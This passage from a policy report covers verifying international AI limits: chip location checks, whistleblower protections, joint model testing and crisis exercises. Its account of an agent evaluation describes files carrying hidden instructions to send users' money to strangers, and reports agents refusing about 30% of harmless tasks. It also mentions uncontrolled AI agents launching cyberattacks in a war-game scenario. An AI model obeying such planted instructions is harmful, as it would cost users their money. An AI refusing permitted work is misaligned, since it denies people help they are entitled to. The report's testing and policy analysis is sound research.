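Because small clusters are easy to hide, Scher and colleagues would ban groups of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed above, they would need about five years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ operations, but only 18 days to reach 10²², above which the proposal requires approval. The rule would therefore do much more to prevent banned training runs than to catch smaller, unapproved ones.

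Governments would first have to find the chips that already exist. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, a range that shows how little outsiders know. New chips could report their location by replying to a trusted server, which sends a request that only that chip can answer and measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and they have to go both ways, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server.

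A buyer may suspect that a chip that reports its location can also do other things. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in chips the company sold there. Nvidia denied installing any. Both sides would need to be able to examine the design before accepting such a system.

#### Protecting whistleblowers

Better algorithms let developers build a dangerous model with fewer chips, and a few researchers can work on algorithms without leaving much physical evidence. An employee may be the only person who can reveal that a company or a state has broken a ban on such research.

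The EU's AI Office has had an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025. The Future of Life Institute found much weaker protection elsewhere. It criticized Meta for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from disparaging the company, and it urged Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek to establish and publicize whistleblower policies.

Someone who reports a secret state project to a foreign government runs a far greater risk. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed details of Israel's nuclear weapons programme to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. An AI agreement could require each party to let its citizens report violations to an international body. But governments would probably insist on an exception for military secrets, and a government that wanted to cheat could use it to hide its project.

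#### Combining the methods

In 2025, researchers led by Mauricio Baker described six largely independent ways to verify large-scale AI work, some based on chips and monitoring devices and others on people. Their main reason for using several is that a cheat would have to defeat all of them. If three independent methods each have a 30% chance of detecting a violation, the chance that at least one detects it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. In the stag hunt with penalties described earlier, this would reduce the confidence each state needs in the other from about 91% to 55%.

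But the methods are less independent of one another when a government is cheating, because the same ministry might control the data centre, falsify the sales records and threaten the staff. Much of the equipment also needs further development. For now, rivals could realistically exchange documents, compare tests of openly available models and check how quickly the other side answers a warning.

### The international testing network

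Several friendly governments already test models together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in late 2025. It links testing bodies in Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, but China is not a member.

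*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found three published joint exercises. In the first, a November 2024 pilot, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes tested one model on two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, to see how differences in method affected the results. The second, in February 2025, examined whether models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents, and the United States did not take part.

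The American government remains a member of the network but has its own priorities. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the American testing centre, said the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there.

#### How the agents performed

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise. Britain led the part on cyberattacks. In the other part, led by Singapore, two unnamed models attempted 156 tasks involving fraud or the leaking of sensitive information, in English and eight other languages. The tools were simulated, so nobody could lose real money.

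Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed by refusing. Others were harmless requests with a trap. For example, a file the agent had to read might contain a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger, and the agent passed by ignoring it.

The larger model passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and averaged about 46%. The smaller one averaged about 23%. Agents passed 60–70% in the few combinations of model and risk where they did best, compared with about 99% in the best category of the earlier exercise on conversation. The two exercises used different models and tasks, but the gap suggests that models are less safe when they act than when they only talk.

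In these figures, an agent could fail by causing harm, by refusing a harmless request or, in some tasks, by being unable to operate a tool. The larger model therefore did not necessarily cause harm in more than half of the tasks. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks.

#### Why the same test gives different answers

Translation caused some of the differences between countries. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the agent's tool, the tool could stop working. The agent might then appear less safe in that language because of a human mistake.

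People also disagreed about what counts as safe, such as whether an agent in one task may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Some annotators were quicker than others to declare a case impossible to judge. The exercise also used two other AI models as judges. One disagreed with the human annotators in 15–36% of cases and the other in 23–41%, depending on the language. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The AI judges were usually more lenient than people, but they were stricter in Mandarin Chinese.

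Chance also affects the pass rates, because each model attempted the tasks once in each language. A pass rate of 46% on 156 tasks has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

These differences could decide whether a country had complied with an agreement. Suppose a model may be released only if it passes at least half of the tasks. Human annotators in one country pass it on 70 of the 156 tasks, or 45%. An AI judge in another country agrees with them except on 20 failures, which it counts as passes, so its result is 58%. Each country could then accuse the other of bad faith, even though both tested the same model on the same tasks.

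NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the network's first guidance on good practice, addresses part of this problem. It recommends that testers always use the same scoring rules when comparing models. However, it allows them to adapt the wording of prompts to each model when measuring the most it can do, because a badly worded prompt can hide an ability. Two institutes could therefore both follow the guidance and get different results, so they would need to publish their prompts and exchange full records of what the model did.

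The guidance does not cover tests of agents or how to interpret results. After a meeting in Seoul in July, members planned to work on agents next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

#### Who runs the tests

In each of the three exercises, the institutes in charge also ran the models. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running one. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method. The records do not show whether Kenya and Canada chose these roles. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the exercise.

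Access of this kind would matter in a dispute, because a government that has only helped by translating tasks and marking answers cannot repeat a test whose result it doubts. It would have to trust the institute that ran the test, which may belong to the country whose company is under suspicion.

Tanner and colleagues report that in July 2026 a Chinese research academy launched an initiative to pool methods for testing models internationally. The academy and the network could each run the same harmless test on the same openly available model and compare the results. Both sides would learn how much of a future disagreement to attribute to their methods, without revealing any secrets.

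### How to build and judge a crisis exercise

Inspections and tests show whether a government is keeping its promises in normal times, but officials have to rehearse an emergency to learn whether they could handle one. The organisers of an exercise first choose what to test, such as whether the US government could warn Kenya within 24 hours that an American company's AI agent had entered a Kenyan payment firm's systems.

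The organisers then write the true story of the incident, which the players don't know, and a timed series of messages called injects. An inject might be a confusing log from the company or a question from a journalist. Each player receives only what the official they are playing would know at that moment. A control team plays everyone else and answers the players' calls, while observers record who decided what, when, and under which legal power. Afterwards everyone compares accounts, and the organisers write a report listing the faults to fix.

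The organisers should decide in advance how they will judge the result. Useful measures include how many minutes it took an authorised official to answer, whether two governments gave the same account of the facts, and whether someone with the legal power to suspend the agent did so before the deadline. Players' enjoyment of an exercise, or interest in it, does not show that they would be ready for a real incident. An unannounced call at night tests a contact list better than a day of discussion.

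### What exercises on AI have found

On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Canadian government's Privy Council Office held a one-day workshop in Ottawa on AI and national security. About 30 people took part, including intelligence officials, researchers and company representatives. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the five futures the participants discussed, all set in 2030. In the mildest, AI stops improving. In the second, advanced but mostly controllable AI leaves society vulnerable. The other three involve superintelligence: several rival systems under human control, one system controlled by a single power, or one that nobody controls.

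The main finding was that governments should prepare for all five, including the possibility of superintelligence within five years. The report also concludes that managing the risks will probably require cooperation between rival AI powers, and that other governments should build the foundations if those powers are unwilling. As a policy discussion, it did not test whether anyone could carry out the recommendations.

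*RAND's Day After exercises.* RAND developed its "Day After" method in the 1990s for nuclear crises and cyberwar. Players deal with a future crisis, then return to the present and discuss how their government could better prepare for it. In one of the Day After AGI exercises, players acted as senior American officials after a wave of cyberattacks of unknown origin, which turned out to come from AI agents that nobody controlled. Their response depended heavily on whom they blamed, which supports the case for an incident channel.

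In the game *Intelligence Rising*, teams play governments and AI companies that compete and negotiate over several rounds as AI becomes more powerful. Ross Gruetzemacher and three colleagues described patterns from 43 games over four years. Races between the teams were destabilising, and players often made international agreements but struggled to keep them robust. Weak cybersecurity and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. These are the impressions of people who ran the games, not a controlled experiment, but 43 games are better evidence than a single workshop.

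None of the three was designed for officials of rival governments to rehearse together. Nuclear safety offers a model. In June 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency ran a 36-hour simulation of an accident at a Romanian power plant, in which more than 75 countries practised sending warnings, sharing information and advising the public. An AI exercise could start much smaller, with American and Chinese officials using the new incident channel to handle a fictional agent from an invented third country. Neither side would then have to reveal its real plans or play the culprit.

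### What exercises can and cannot reveal

Players are rarely the people who would decide in a real crisis, though in 1983 the American defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, secretly took part in a large war game about a conflict with the Soviet Union. Even real leaders know that nobody will die in a game, so they may take risks they would avoid in a real crisis. They may also hide their true intentions from a rival.

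The designers of an exercise also choose its scenarios. In the Canadian workshop, three of the five scenarios involved superintelligence, and the summary lists international cooperation as the possible response to each. The participants had already received a background paper on the scenarios. Their support for cooperation is therefore weak evidence that cooperation would work. A designer who expected AI to remain an ordinary technology would have written different scenarios and probably reached different conclusions.

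Exercises are much more reliable at exposing practical faults, because these faults appear whoever takes part and whatever the scenario. For example, a telephone number may be out of date, or two agencies may each believe that the other has the power to shut down a data centre. A company's engineers may also need approval from a lawyer who cannot be reached before they can share logs with a foreign government.

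An exercise can reveal a fault without leading anyone to fix it. In 2019 the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise with 12 states about an influenza pandemic that began in China. The draft report, finished that October, described confusion over which federal agency was in charge. When the coronavirus reached the United States a few months later, officials faced much of the same confusion. After an AI exercise, each fault should have a deadline and a named official responsible for fixing it, and the organisers should repeat the part that failed.
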